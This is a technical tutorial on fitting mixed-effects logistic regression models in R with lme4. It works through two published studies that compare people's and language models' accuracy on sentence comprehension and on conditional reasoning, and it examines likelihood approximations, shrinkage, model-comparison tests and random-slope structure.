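Each item is a short text followed by a yes/no question. The texts use common verbs and proper names, with no pronouns or negation. For example, one text is "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", and the question is whether anyone kissed Molly. The right answer is no. Half of the texts mention three people and half mention five. In each half, the right answer is yes for ten questions and no for ten.

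The language models were ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bard, Gemini, Llama 2, Falcon and Mixtral. Dentella and colleagues put every question to each language model three times in each of two settings. In the open-length setting answers could be any length, and in the one-word setting the prompt asked for a single word. The people were all native speakers of English. Each worked in only one setting and saw half of the questions, also three times each.

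| | Units | Questions per unit | Settings per unit | Replies per unit | Total replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 400 | 20 | 1 | 60 | 24,000 |
| Language models | 7 | 40 | 2 | 240 | 1,680 |

The total is 25,680, but the abstract gives 26,680 data points. The extra 1,000 is probably an addition error, since two attention checks per person would add 800 replies, or 2,400 if each appeared three times. With either total, people supplied about 93% of the data.

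The language models were scored leniently. An open-length reply counted as right if it contained no clear error, even if it never answered the question directly. In the one-word setting, only the first relevant part of a reply was scored.

The model for accuracy was

`accuracy ~ setting * agent + (1 | item) + (1 | unit)`

The asterisk makes R include setting, agent and their interaction, so the gap between people and language models can differ between the two settings. The model's six parameters are four coefficients and the variances of the item and unit shifts.

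### The likelihood

The software fits the model by maximum likelihood, which means it searches for the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable. This is difficult because that probability depends on the shifts, which are unobserved.

Take a single item that four respondents answered, three of them correctly, and leave out the unit shifts for now. If the item's shift b were known, the probability of these four answers would be p³(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + e^−(β0 + b)). With β0 = 0, it is 0.063 for b = 0, 0.105 for b = 1 and 0.014 for b = −1. Since b is unknown, the software averages over all possible values, giving each the weight it has in the normal distribution:

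L(β0, σ) = ∫ p(b)³ (1 − p(b)) φ(b) db

Here φ is the density of a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For β0 = 0 and σ = 1, the integral is 0.0585. The estimates are the values of β0 and σ that maximise the likelihood over all the data.

If a model has only item shifts, the answers to one item don't depend on the shift of any other item. The likelihood is then a product of integrals, one per item, as Ly, Christensen and colleagues explain in *Fitting generalized linear mixed-effects models using lme4*. A computer can easily calculate 40 such integrals.

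Crossed units prevent this split, because each answer depends on both an item's shift and a unit's shift, and each unit answered many items. Averaging over Bard's shift involves its answers to all 40 items, which depend on all 40 item shifts. Each person saw only one of two lists of 20 questions, but the language models answered both, so the integral can't be divided by list either. The result is a single integral over 447 unknown shifts, 40 for items and 407 for units. Evaluating it at every combination of just five values per shift would take 5^447 calculations, a number with 313 digits.

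### The Laplace approximation

When answers are scored as right or wrong, this integral has no exact formula. The usual solution, and the default in lme4, is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the function inside the integral with a normal curve of known area.

1. It chooses trial values for the coefficients and the variances.
2. It finds the set of shifts at which the function is highest. These are the most probable shifts, given the answers and the trial values.
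3. It measures how sharply the function curves downwards around this peak.
4. It calculates the area under a normal curve with the same height and curvature, and uses this as the likelihood.
5. It changes the trial values and repeats steps 2 to 4 until the likelihood stops rising.

For the item with three right answers out of four, the function p³(1 − p)φ(b) reaches its peak of 0.0321 at b = 0.505. The curvature of its logarithm there is 4p(1 − p) + 1/σ² = 1.94. The area under the matching normal curve is 0.0321 × √(2π/1.94) = 0.0577, about 1.3% below the exact 0.0585.

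Adaptive Gauss–Hermite quadrature, which is more accurate, evaluates the function at several points around the peak and adds up the results with fixed weights. According to *Computation and application of generalized linear mixed model derivatives using lme4* (2020), the Laplace approximation is the same method with a single point. For the item above, five points already give 0.0585. But lme4 offers quadrature only for models with one random intercept and no other random effects. Dentella and colleagues could have used it to compare the language models with each other, because the only random effect in that comparison was an intercept for items. For the comparison with people, lme4 offers only the Laplace approximation or a rougher version of it. Bayesian fitting is an alternative for crossed designs.

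The loss of accuracy depends mainly on the number of answers behind each shift. Ly and colleagues describe a trial on toenail infections with about 6.5 yes/no observations per patient, where the functions are far from normal curves and reliable results require quadrature. Bates (2024), in the mailing-list post *nAGQ*, calls the Laplace approximation "more than adequate" for groups with 500 binary observations each. In the comprehension test, each item has 642 replies and each person 60. The hardest cases are the 51 people who made no mistakes, since a perfect score sets no upper limit on ability. If the standard deviation between units is 1.5 and all items are of average difficulty, the approximation for such a person is still only about 0.3% too high, so it is unlikely to have affected the results much.

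### Shrinkage

The peak in step 2 also provides the estimate of each shift. For a single item, the peak is where

(right answers) − (right answers expected at b) = b/σ².

With three right answers out of four, β0 = 0 and σ = 1, the equation becomes 3 − 4p = b, which gives b = 0.505. The expected number of right answers is then 2.495, or 0.505 below the observed three. The raw log-odds is ln(3/1) = 1.10, more than twice this estimate. The normal distribution has pulled the estimate towards zero, an effect of partial pooling called shrinkage.

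| Right answers | Standard deviation of items (σ) | Raw log-odds | Estimated shift | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 55.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 62.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 2 | 1.10 | 0.84 | 69.8% |
| 30 of 40 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 72.6% |
| 300 of 400 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 74.7% |

Shrinkage is stronger when the items resemble each other and weaker when there are more answers. With 642 answers per item, the shifts in the comprehension test shrink very little. Of those answers, 600 come from people and 42 from language models, so an item's estimated difficulty is essentially its difficulty for people.

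### From coefficients to probabilities

The baseline is people in the open-length setting. Dividing each published coefficient by its z value recovers the standard error.

| Term | Coefficient | z | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept (people, open-length) | 3.270 | 16.190 | 0.20 |
| Agent (language models) | −3.508 | −6.103 | 0.57 |
| Setting (one-word) | −0.228 | −1.561 | 0.15 |
| Agent × setting | 1.276 | 6.833 | 0.19 |

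The coefficients add up to one log-odds for each combination. For language models in the one-word setting, all four terms apply.

| | Open-length | One-word |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.270, or 96% | 3.270 − 0.228 = 3.042, or 95% |
| Language models | 3.270 − 3.508 = −0.238, or 44% | 3.270 − 3.508 − 0.228 + 1.276 = 0.810, or 69% |

These probabilities are for a typical item and a typical unit, and the people's average accuracy was lower, at about 90%. The setting made a difference of 25 points for the language models but hardly mattered for people, who gave one-word answers in both settings. Adding agent to the model, and then the interaction between agent and setting, improved the fit significantly in likelihood-ratio tests.

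A mixed model takes the scores as given, but some of them are disputed. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 350 new participants to judge the language models' 840 open-length replies. Using a threshold of 80% agreement, the participants accepted 191 replies originally marked wrong and rejected 54 originally marked right. Rescoring these replies would raise the models' open-length accuracy by about 16 percentage points, well over half of the difference in their accuracy between the two settings. Much of the interaction may therefore come from how the long answers were scored.

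Rakshit and colleagues also repeated the test with 120 people. Accuracy was 85% when the text and the question appeared together and 73% when the question came afterwards and people could not reread the text. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that the original figure was higher than 85% partly because it included the attention checks, although Dentella and colleagues write that their figure excluded them.

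Dentella and colleagues used the same formula for stability, which they defined as giving the same answer all three times. The coefficients imply that a typical person was stable on 91% of items in the open-length setting and a typical language model on 71%. In the one-word setting, the figures were 90% and 80%. They treated anything above 50% as evidence that a language model was not answering at random. The threshold should be 25%, the chance that three coin tosses all agree, so the evidence against random answering is stronger than they claimed.

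### What the unit intercept does

The agent effect and its interaction with setting are estimated from the same replies, but the standard error of the agent effect is three times as large because of the unit intercept.

Without a unit intercept, the model would treat the 840 open-length replies from language models as if each came from a different system. With it, the uncertainty about the agent effect also depends on the number of systems, as in the earlier example with two people and two AI systems. The squared standard error is approximately

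σ²_unit/7 + σ²_unit/200 + noise from individual replies,

where 200 is the number of people in the open-length setting. A σ_unit of about 1.5 reproduces the published figure, since √(2.25/7 + 2.25/200) = 0.58. The setting effect for people offers a check. It compares two separate groups of 200 people, so its standard error should be about √(2.25/200 + 2.25/200) = 0.15, which it is.

Nearly all of the uncertainty about the agent effect comes from the first term. The table shows how the standard error would change with a different design, according to the same calculation.

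| Design | Standard error of the agent effect |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.57 |
| Unlimited questions and runs | 0.57 |
| Ten times as many people | 0.57 |
| 14 language models | 0.41 |
| 31 language models | 0.29 |

Only adding more language models would reduce the standard error much. Having one language model play many different people would not help, because characters simulated on the same model are not independent of each other, as *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to plan sample sizes by the number of independent units, and gives separate runs of a model as one example. Counting runs is reasonable for a conclusion about one language model, but the independent unit for a conclusion about language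 models in general is the language model.

The interaction has a smaller standard error because every system answered in both settings, so each system's own shift cancels out. The remaining uncertainty comes from noise in the systems' replies and from the difference between the two groups of people. When Dentella and colleagues analysed the language models alone, the setting effect was 1.037 with a z value of 8.872, which implies a standard error of 0.117. For people, the standard error of the setting effect is 0.146. Combining the two gives √(0.117² + 0.146²) = 0.187, which matches the published standard error of the interaction.

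This precision depends on the assumption that the switch to one-word answers helps every language model equally, because the formula has no random slope for setting. The study's own results contradict that assumption. The effect differed between the seven systems, with a chi-squared value of 43.4 where chance alone would give about 6. This implies that the size of the effect has a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 between systems. Including this variation would raise the standard error of the interaction from 0.19 to about 0.35 and lower its z value from 6.8 to about 3.7, which is still significant.

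The agent effect has a different weakness, because the formula assumes one variance for all units and 400 of the 407 units are people. The estimated uncertainty about language models therefore depends mainly on how much people differ from each other. The seven systems seem to have differed less. The chi-squared value for differences between them was 202.8, again with 6 expected by chance, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 instead of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of the agent effect would be about 0.37. However, a standard deviation estimated from seven systems is very uncertain, and a true value anywhere from 0.6 to 2.0 would be compatible with this estimate. An analyst can give people and AI systems separate variances, but the variance for AI systems would then be estimated from only seven values.

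Despite all of this, the agent effect is still statistically significant. The p-value is about 0.001 even when the test uses a t distribution with six degrees of freedom to account for there being only seven systems. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4.6 to −2.4, which corresponds to an accuracy between 20% and 71% for the typical language model in the open-length setting.

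### Whether seven chosen systems are a sample

Dentella and colleagues chose the seven systems to represent the state of the art, not at random. Some are closely related. ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 both come from OpenAI, and Bard and Gemini from Google. Systems from different companies can also be related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared the parameters of language models and confirmed that Miqu-70B, from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B. Training data overlap too, and newer models learn partly from text that older ones generated.

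Features that all language models share are part of the agent effect and cause no problem for a conclusion about language models of the same period, but features that only some of them share reduce the effective sample size. If the shifts within the OpenAI pair and within the Google pair correlate at 0.5, the seven systems provide as much information as 5.4 independent ones.

Statisticians disagree about how many levels a random effect needs. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, report rules of thumb of five to eight in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology. They simulated plants growing on two to eight mountains and tested whether temperature affected the plants' height. When the mountains differed only in average plant height, false positives stayed near 5% even with two mountains. This is reassuring for the effect of setting, because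 each language model answered in both settings, just as each mountain had a range of temperatures. It does not help with the agent effect, because units are nested in agent and the differences between units do not cancel out. Oberpriller and colleagues also found that results became overconfident when the effect of temperature varied between mountains and the statistical model left out this variation. Omitting the random slope for setting causes the same problem here.

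The alternative is to treat the systems as fixed. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a fixed effect for each language model and a random effect for each question. Dentella and colleagues did the same when they compared the seven models with each other. A fixed-effects analysis can also compare people with the average of these seven systems, and the standard error of that difference would be about 0.14 instead of 0.57. Choosing between fixed and random effects for systems is like choosing between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy for questions.

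Bolker (2024), in *choosing random effects terms in mixed models*, recommends random effects for categories whose levels are exchangeable, meaning that their names carry no relevant information. This describes the 400 participants well but the language models poorly, since anyone who knew the field in 2023 would have expected ChatGPT-4 to do better than ChatGPT-3.5. Rakshit and colleagues go further and call it "nonsensical" to combine data from different language models, because they differ in architecture and training data.

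An average of unlike systems can still answer a question about the group, just as an average of people can, though it depends on which systems are included. Bard had an estimated log-odds of −0.69, and ChatGPT-4's accuracy of 83% corresponds to 1.59. Replacing Bard with a second system as good as ChatGPT-4 would have raised the language models' average by about 0.33. This is small compared with the gap of 3.5, so the conclusion that people did better than the prominent chatbots of early 2024 doesn't depend on the choice of any one system. The standard error of 0.57 is a rough guide to how other chatbots of that period might have compared, but it doesn't apply to later ones, because they did not exist when the seven were chosen.

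### The best system against the best people

Dentella and colleagues expected the objection that the best language model, rather than the average one, should represent the group, so they compared ChatGPT-4 with the best people. Because 51 people answered every question correctly and ChatGPT-4 did not, they concluded that even the best language model performed significantly worse than the best humans.

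Comparing the best person with the best language model favours people, because 400 people took the test and only seven models did. The highest of 400 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, while the highest of seven lies only about 1.35 above it. If people and language models had the same normal distribution of ability, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the best person would still be ahead of the best model by an average of about 2.4 on the log-odds scale.

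A perfect score was also easier for a person than for ChatGPT-4, since each person gave 60 replies and ChatGPT-4 gave 240. A respondent who is right 99% of the time has a 55% chance of getting all of 60 independent replies right, but a 9% chance of getting all of 240 right. Repeated answers to the same question are not independent, which narrows this difference but does not remove it.

A fairer test would compare ChatGPT-4 with the best of seven people drawn at random. Because 51 of the 400 people had perfect scores, a group of seven would include at least one perfect scorer about 62% of the time. People would probably still have done better in early 2024, but by less than in the original comparison. In December 2025, Rakshit and colleagues gave the same questions to two newer OpenAI systems, o1-mini and GPT-5, and both answered all of them correctly.

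## Conditional sentences in four languages: testing effects by comparing models

Researchers often test several effects by fitting a series of statistical models, each with one more term than the last, and checking whether each added term improves the fit. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, applies this method to judgements that 313 people and 25 language models made about sentences of the form "if A, then B" in Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish. The researchers tested the language models in October and November 2025.

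### The test

People often read more into a conditional sentence than logic requires. If Mary promises Paul €50 for mowing the lawn, most people conclude that he gets nothing if he doesn't mow it. The researchers call such a promise a standard conditional. In a "biscuit" conditional, such as "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", the second part holds either way, because John's hunger has no effect on the pizza.

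Each item consists of a short context, a conditional sentence, and a question about whether the second part of the sentence is true, based on what the speaker said. Each language has 54 items, half with standard conditionals and half with biscuit conditionals.

| | Items per language | First part | Second part | Expected answer, standard | Expected answer, biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True control | 18 | True | True | Yes | Yes |
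| False control | 18 | True | False | No | No |
| Critical | 18 | False | Not stated | No | Yes |

The researchers divided the items into three lists using a Latin square, a rotation that ensures no person sees two versions of the same item. Each person answered one list of 18 of the 54 items, plus nine filler questions, in their native language. Each language model answered all three lists in all four languages.

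| | Units | Answers per unit | Critical answers per unit | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 313 | 18 | 6 | 5,634 |
| Language models | 25 | 216 | 72 | 5,400 |

The totals leave out the fillers. People and AI systems contributed almost equal amounts of data, unlike in the comprehension test, where people supplied 93% of it. But the 5,400 answers come from only 25 systems.

### What counts as correct

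On the critical items, "correct" means the reading people usually infer. Logic alone doesn't settle whether Paul got €50, since Mary never said what would happen if he left the lawn alone. A respondent who answers that it is impossible to tell makes no logical error but scores zero.

People also often depart from the usual reading. They gave the expected answer to about 88% of the critical standard items but only 57% of the critical biscuit items, so the scoring counts 43% of their biscuit answers as errors.

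Two simple strategies explain much of the language models' results. A system that follows the truth table of logic gets all the controls right and all the critical items wrong, scoring 36 out of 54 (67%). A system that reads every "if" as "if and only if" also gets the critical standard items right, scoring 45 out of 54 (83%). Morosi and colleagues put 12 of the 25 systems in the first group and eight in the second. Llama 3.3 had the highest average, 83%, which matches the second strategy's score.

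The researchers sorted people's typed answers into true, false and undetermined, but describe only true and false for the language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11% on critical standard items and 3% on critical biscuit items. If it had answered only true or false, these scores would mean that it usually claimed that Paul got the money and that there was no pizza. More likely, it often answered that it couldn't tell, and the researchers marked this as wrong.

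They also excluded people who got fewer than six of their nine fillers right, but mention no such rule for language models. DistilBERT, a small model trained to copy answers out of a passage, got none of its 216 items right but stayed in the analysis. Without it, the language models' average would rise from about 65% to 67%.

### The likelihood-ratio test

The test compares the maximised log-likelihood of a smaller model, ℓ0, to that of a larger one, ℓ1:

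χ² = 2(ℓ1 − ℓ0)

If the added terms have no real effect, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each added parameter. With one degree of freedom, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in 5% of cases.

For example, suppose that people get 60 of 100 answers right and AI systems 45 of 100, and leave out the random shifts. The smaller model has a single accuracy of 52.5% for everyone:

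ℓ0 = 105 ln 0.525 + 95 ln 0.475 = −138.38

The larger model has a separate accuracy for each group:

ℓ1 = 60 ln 0.60 + 40 ln 0.40 + 45 ln 0.45 + 55 ln 0.55 = −136.11

The statistic is 2 × 2.264 = 4.53, with a p-value of 0.033. The data are about 9.6 (e^2.264) times as probable under the larger model. A larger model always fits at least as well as a smaller model nested in it, so the test checks whether the improvement is greater than an irrelevant term would produce.

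The two models must be *nested*, meaning that fixing some parameters of the larger one, usually at zero, turns it into the smaller one. Morosi and colleagues tested whether accuracy depended on a language model's openness (open or closed) and on its architecture. A model with only openness and a model with only architecture are not nested, so this test can't compare them directly. The researchers instead tested whether adding each factor improved a model that lacked it.

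Both models must also be fitted to the same rows of data. If the predictor added in the larger model has missing values, R silently drops those rows from that model, and the two log-likelihoods can no longer be compared.

### Five steps

The baseline model had an intercept and random intercepts for units and items. The researchers then added terms in an order based on theory. The "prompt" term is the difference between critical and control items, and the "conditional" term is the difference between standard and biscuit sentences.

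| Step | Term added | χ² | Degrees of freedom | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditional | 0.03 | 1 | 0.856 |
| 2 | Prompt | 38.74 | 1 | < 0.001 |
| 3 | Prompt × conditional | 33.70 | 1 | < 0.001 |
| 4 | Agent | 25.73 | 1 | < 0.001 |
| 5 | Prompt × agent | 762.85 | 1 | < 0.001 |

The researchers seem to have kept conditional after step 1, even though it had not improved the fit and a note to the published table says that later models left out such terms. If they had dropped it, step 3 would have added two parameters, the conditional effect and its interaction with prompt. The table gives one degree of freedom for that step, and conditional appears in the final model. With two degrees of freedom, 33.70 would still be highly significant.

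The final model has these coefficients. Its baseline is people answering biscuit control items.

| Term | Coefficient | z | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 2.24 | 12.56 | 0.18 |
| Prompt (critical) | −1.88 | −6.60 | 0.28 |
| Conditional (standard) | −0.77 | −3.33 | 0.23 |
| Agent (language model) | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Prompt × conditional | 3.07 | 7.67 | 0.40 |
| Prompt × agent | −3.19 | −25.75 | 0.12 |

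In the final model, the agent coefficient is tiny (0.13) and not significant, although adding agent at step 4 clearly improved the fit. The step 4 model had no interaction between prompt and agent, so its agent coefficient was an average gap over all items. The final model includes that interaction and uses control items as the baseline, so its agent coefficient is the gap on control items only. The gap on critical items is 0.13 − 3.19 = −3.06. Two thirds of the items are controls, so the average gap is roughly ⅔ × 0.13 + ⅓ × (−3.06) = −0.93.

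| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Control, biscuit | 90% | 91% |
| Control, standard | 81% | 83% |
| Critical, biscuit | 59% | 6% |
| Critical, standard | 93% | 40% |

These are probabilities for a typical item and a typical unit. When a model contains an interaction, the coefficient of either factor alone describes only that factor's effect at the baseline level of the other. If the researchers had made critical items the baseline, the agent coefficient would have been −3.06, and the model's fit and predictions would have been the same. A reader who saw only the line "agent, 0.13, p = 0.54" might conclude that people and language models performed equally well.

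### The risks of adding terms one by one

Step 1 shows that a real effect can fail a test because of when it is tested. Standard sentences were harder than biscuit sentences on control items (−0.77) and much easier on critical items (−0.77 + 3.07 = 2.30). These two effects largely cancel out when averaged over all items, so the conditional term seemed irrelevant until the model included the interaction. Dropping every term that failed, along with its interactions, would have missed one of the largest effects in the study.

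The same could have happened to agent. If language models had been better than people by 1.5 on control items and worse by 3 on critical items, the average gap would have been zero, and step 4 would probably have shown no significant effect of agent. It is safer to decide in advance which interactions matter and test them whether or not their component effects are significant.

Multiple tests also produce more false positives. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of at least one false positive when no effect is real. The software calculates the p-values in the final model as if the researchers had chosen that model from the start, so they don't reflect the search that led to it. Testing effects in an order based on theory limits this problem. The results of steps 2 to 5 are far too large for it to matter here, but it would matter for a result with a p-value of 0.03.

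### Testing whether a variance is zero

The same test can show whether a random effect is needed. The earlier values of 1,264 for units and 2,143.8 for items come from removing each random intercept from the baseline model. Each removal drops one parameter, the intercept's variance.

A variance is an average of squared deviations, so it cannot be negative. The software lme4 enforces this in its calculations. Ly and colleagues explain that lme4 constructs the matrix of variances by multiplying a factor by its own transpose. For a single random intercept, this means squaring a number.

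When an ordinary coefficient's true value is zero, its estimate can be slightly positive or slightly negative, and either improves the fit a little, but a variance estimate cannot be negative. If the items in a sample differ less than expected by chance, the best estimate of the variance is exactly zero, the two models are identical, and the statistic is zero. This happens in about half of all samples when the true variance is zero. A discussion on an R mailing list, *Statistical significance of random-effects (lme4 or others)*, describes the statistic's distribution as an equal mixture of a constant zero and a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

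The correct p-value is therefore half the usual one. A statistic of 3.0 has an ordinary p-value of 0.083 and a corrected one of 0.042, and the 5% threshold falls from 3.84 to 2.71. *GLMM review, revisited*, a 2008 post to another list, also notes that the uncorrected test is conservative. Using that test leads researchers to leave out random effects they need. For statistics of 1,264 and 2,143.8, the correction makes no practical difference.

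The study also contains a case at the boundary. When Morosi and colleagues added a random intercept for language to a model of the language models' answers, the statistic was 0.000. Average accuracy ranged only from 63.9% in English to 65.2% in Catalan, a spread of 1.3 percentage points. Four samples of 1,350 independent answers with the same true accuracy would typically spread over about 2.7 points. The languages differed less than expected by chance, so the estimated variance was zero. (Whether four languages are enough to estimate a variance is a separate problem.)

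### Wald tests and the parametric bootstrap

The z values in the coefficient table come from Wald tests, which divide each estimate by its standard error. A Wald test requires fitting only the larger model, whereas a likelihood-ratio test requires fitting both models. With large samples and moderate effects, z² is close to the likelihood-ratio χ². For the interaction between prompt and agent, z² is 663 and χ² is 763.

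The two can differ greatly when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose people get 50 of 100 answers right and an AI system gets either 95 or 99, again leaving out the random shifts.

| AI system's score | Difference in log-odds | Wald z² | Likelihood-ratio χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 2.94 | 34.6 | 56.9 |
| 99 of 100 | 4.60 | 20.1 | 77.3 |

The second difference is larger, but its Wald statistic is smaller because the standard error grows faster than the estimate. Statisticians call this the Hauck–Donner effect, and it is why the lecture notes *generalized linear mixed models* describe the Wald approximation as "sometimes awful". *Mixed Models*, a guide from SSCC, a computing service at the University of Wisconsin, advises against Wald tests for generalised models altogether.

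Likelihood-ratio tests have a weakness too, since they rely on a chi-squared approximation. In a mailing-list question, Goedhart quotes two experts on this. Douglas Bates prefers likelihood-ratio tests to Wald tests for these models, while Ben Bolker warns that likelihood-ratio tests produce too many false positives unless the number of groups is large. Both can be right, because likelihood-ratio tests can be better than Wald tests and still be unreliable with few groups. For an effect of agent, the relevant groups are the 25 language models.

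The parametric bootstrap avoids the approximation by simulation.

1. Fit the smaller model to the real data.
2. Use it to simulate a new set of answers for the same units and items.
3. Fit both models to the simulated answers and calculate χ².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. The p-value is the share of simulated χ² values at least as large as the real one.

SSCC counts this among the most reliable methods, but it takes much longer because 1,000 simulations require fitting 2,000 models. The R package guide *inference where lme4 says no* also recommends it for testing fixed effects when an estimated variance is zero. Some other methods fail in that case because they need derivatives that don't exist at the boundary.

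The bootstrap cannot correct a model that leaves out a source of variation, because it simulates data from the fitted model and so leaves out the same variation.

### Random slopes

The five-step model leaves out one such source. Its only random effect for units is an intercept, so it treats a language model that is better than average on control items as better by the same amount on critical ones. The two strategies described earlier don't fit this pattern. A system that follows the truth table and one that reads "if" as "if and only if" both answer every control item correctly, but on the critical items the first scores 0% and the second 50%.

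A *random slope* lets the size of an effect vary between units. With a slope for prompt, the terms for one unit become

(β0 + w_unit) + (β_prompt + s_unit) · prompt,

where s_unit is the difference between this unit's prompt effect and the average one. In R, the random part changes from `(1 | unit)` to `(1 + prompt | unit)`. This adds two parameters, the variance of the slopes and their correlation with the intercepts.

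Morosi and colleagues tested a slope of this kind for the difference between standard and biscuit sentences, using only the language models' answers. Adding it improved the fit by χ²(2) = 106.04, with the degrees of freedom in brackets. The scores on critical items, each a percentage of 36 answers, show why the fit improved.

| Language model | Standard | Biscuit | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
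| Llama 3.3 | 97% | 17% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 3% | +1.5 |
| Falcon 7B | 6% | 47% | −2.7 |

The researchers also found that the average difference between standard and biscuit sentences was similar in people and language models (χ² = 0.116, p = 0.73). But the table shows that some systems distinguish strongly between the two kinds of sentence, some hardly at all and one in the wrong direction. The average for such a mixed group can match the average for people by coincidence, so the similarity is little evidence of how the systems work.

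The study's main result is the interaction between prompt and agent. Testing it requires a random slope for prompt, which no reported model has. The omission affects the interaction's standard error, which is only 0.12. When the researchers analysed the critical items alone, the agent effect was −3.50 with a z value of −10.83, so its standard error was 0.32. That analysis doesn't need a slope for prompt because all its items are critical, and the random intercept already captures how much units differ on them.

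The interaction is the gap on critical items minus the gap on control items. It should be much more precise than the gap on critical items only if a system's shift is nearly the same on both kinds of item, as a model without slopes assumes. The standard error of the gap on control items is about 0.21. The standard error of the interaction is therefore √(0.32² + 0.21²) = 0.38 if systems' shifts on the two kinds of item are unrelated, and about 0.28 if they correlate at 0.5.

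| | Standard error of the interaction | z |
|---|---|---|
| Published model, no slopes | 0.12 | −25.75 |
| Shifts correlate at 0.5 | 0.28 | about −11 |
| Shifts unrelated | 0.38 | about −8 |

The interaction is highly significant in every row, so the conclusion that language models fell behind people specifically on critical items is safe. The same conclusion would not have been safe if the effect were small, because with a reported standard error of 0.12 and a true one of 0.28 to 0.38, a significant interaction would appear about 40% to 50% of the time when none existed.

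The analysis of critical items also found no significant effect of openness, architecture or training, but it had little power to detect differences between types of language model. The standard error of 0.32 implies that units differ on critical items with a standard deviation of about 1.5. With 11 closed and 14 open systems, the difference between the two types would have a standard error of about 1.5 × √(1/11 + 1/14) = 0.6. Even a difference of 1 on the log-odds scale, such as 50% against 73%, would usually go undetected.

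### Barr's rule

*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) gives the main guideline on random slopes, which comes from experimental psychology: use the "maximal" structure that the design allows. If a factor varies within respondents, and each respondent gives several answers at each level, the model should include a by-respondent random slope for that factor. The same applies to items. A factor that varies only between respondents cannot have a by-respondent slope. Agent is such a factor, because no respondent is both a person and a language model.

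They supported the rule by simulating 100,000 experiments for each setting, with 24 participants and 12 or 24 items. In the design below, every item appeared in both conditions, and the true effect of condition was zero on average but varied across participants and items. The significance level was 5%.

| Analysis | False positives, 12 items | False positives, 24 items |
|---|---|---|
| Random intercepts only | 44% | 50% |
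| By-participant ANOVA (F1) | 18% | 14% |
| Maximal model | 6% | 6% |

The model with only random intercepts did worse than F1, which leaves out item variation. Adding items made it worse, because additional answers reduce the random noise but not the variation between participants in the size of the effect. Including random intercepts for both units and items therefore does not guarantee that a result generalises.

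The original guideline was inadequate for interactions. It required no slope for an interaction if one of the factors varied only between units, so Morosi and colleagues would not have needed one. Barr (2013) corrected this a few months later in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*. An interaction between a factor that varies between units and one that varies within them, such as the interaction of agent and prompt, needs a slope for the within-unit factor. Barr simulated such a design with 24 units.

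| Answers per unit in each condition | False positives without the slope | False positives with it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 6% |
| 8 | 27% | 6% |
| 16 | 40% | 6% |

Each language model in the conditionals study gave 72 critical and 144 control answers, far more than in the simulation.

The choice of slope also matters. In a three-factor design, a model with only the slope relevant to the tested interaction kept the false positive rate between 5% and 6%. A model with every slope except that one did worse than a model with no slopes, with false positive rates of 24% and 20% respectively at 16 answers per condition. The slope for sentence type (standard or biscuit) in the conditionals study therefore can't make up for the missing slope for prompt.

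### The case for simpler models

Following the maximal rule strictly would increase the conditionals model from 8 parameters to 19, including the six fixed effects. Each unit would need an intercept, slopes for prompt, conditional and their interaction, and all the correlations between them, which makes ten parameters. Each item would also need a slope for agent, since some questions may be harder for people and others for language models. Each person answered only three critical standard items and three critical biscuit items, so the data contain little information about individual people's slopes.

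Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) argue in *Parsimonious Mixed Models* that when the software fails to find a stable solution for such a model, the usual cause is a model too complex for the data, not a poor algorithm. Even if the software finds a solution, the estimates may be impossible to interpret, as with the correlation of exactly −1.00 in the constructed reaction times. *Specifying the Random Effect Structure in Linear Mixed Effect Models* found in simulations that the software failed much more often as models became more complex.

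Maximal models can also miss real effects. In *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) simulated 50 people responding to 20 items in two conditions. The true effect was 25 milliseconds and did not vary between people or items. This is the worst case for a maximal model because none of its slopes are necessary.

| Model | False positives | Power |
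|---|---|---|
| Maximal | 3.0% | 36.4% |
| Random intercepts only | 5.1% | 45.5% |

They recommend starting with the maximal model and simplifying it in steps, first removing the correlations and then the slopes, until a further step would significantly worsen the fit. For these tests they use a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.05. The threshold sets the balance between fit and simplicity, since the procedure would always choose the simplest model at 0 and the most complex at 1. When the slopes varied little, this procedure had more power than the maximal model, and its false-positive rate was not substantially higher than the maximal model's worst rate.

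One step of the procedure uses a likelihood-ratio test to choose between a model with a slope only for participants and a model with a slope only for items. Bolker points out that the test isn't valid here because neither model is nested in the other.

The direction of the search also matters. In simulations by Barr and colleagues, removing slopes from the maximal model worked fairly well. Starting with intercepts and adding slopes in an arbitrary order produced too many false positives, because the procedure stopped if the first slope failed its test, without testing the second. Considering every available slope at each step largely solved this problem, but gave only slightly more power than the maximal model.

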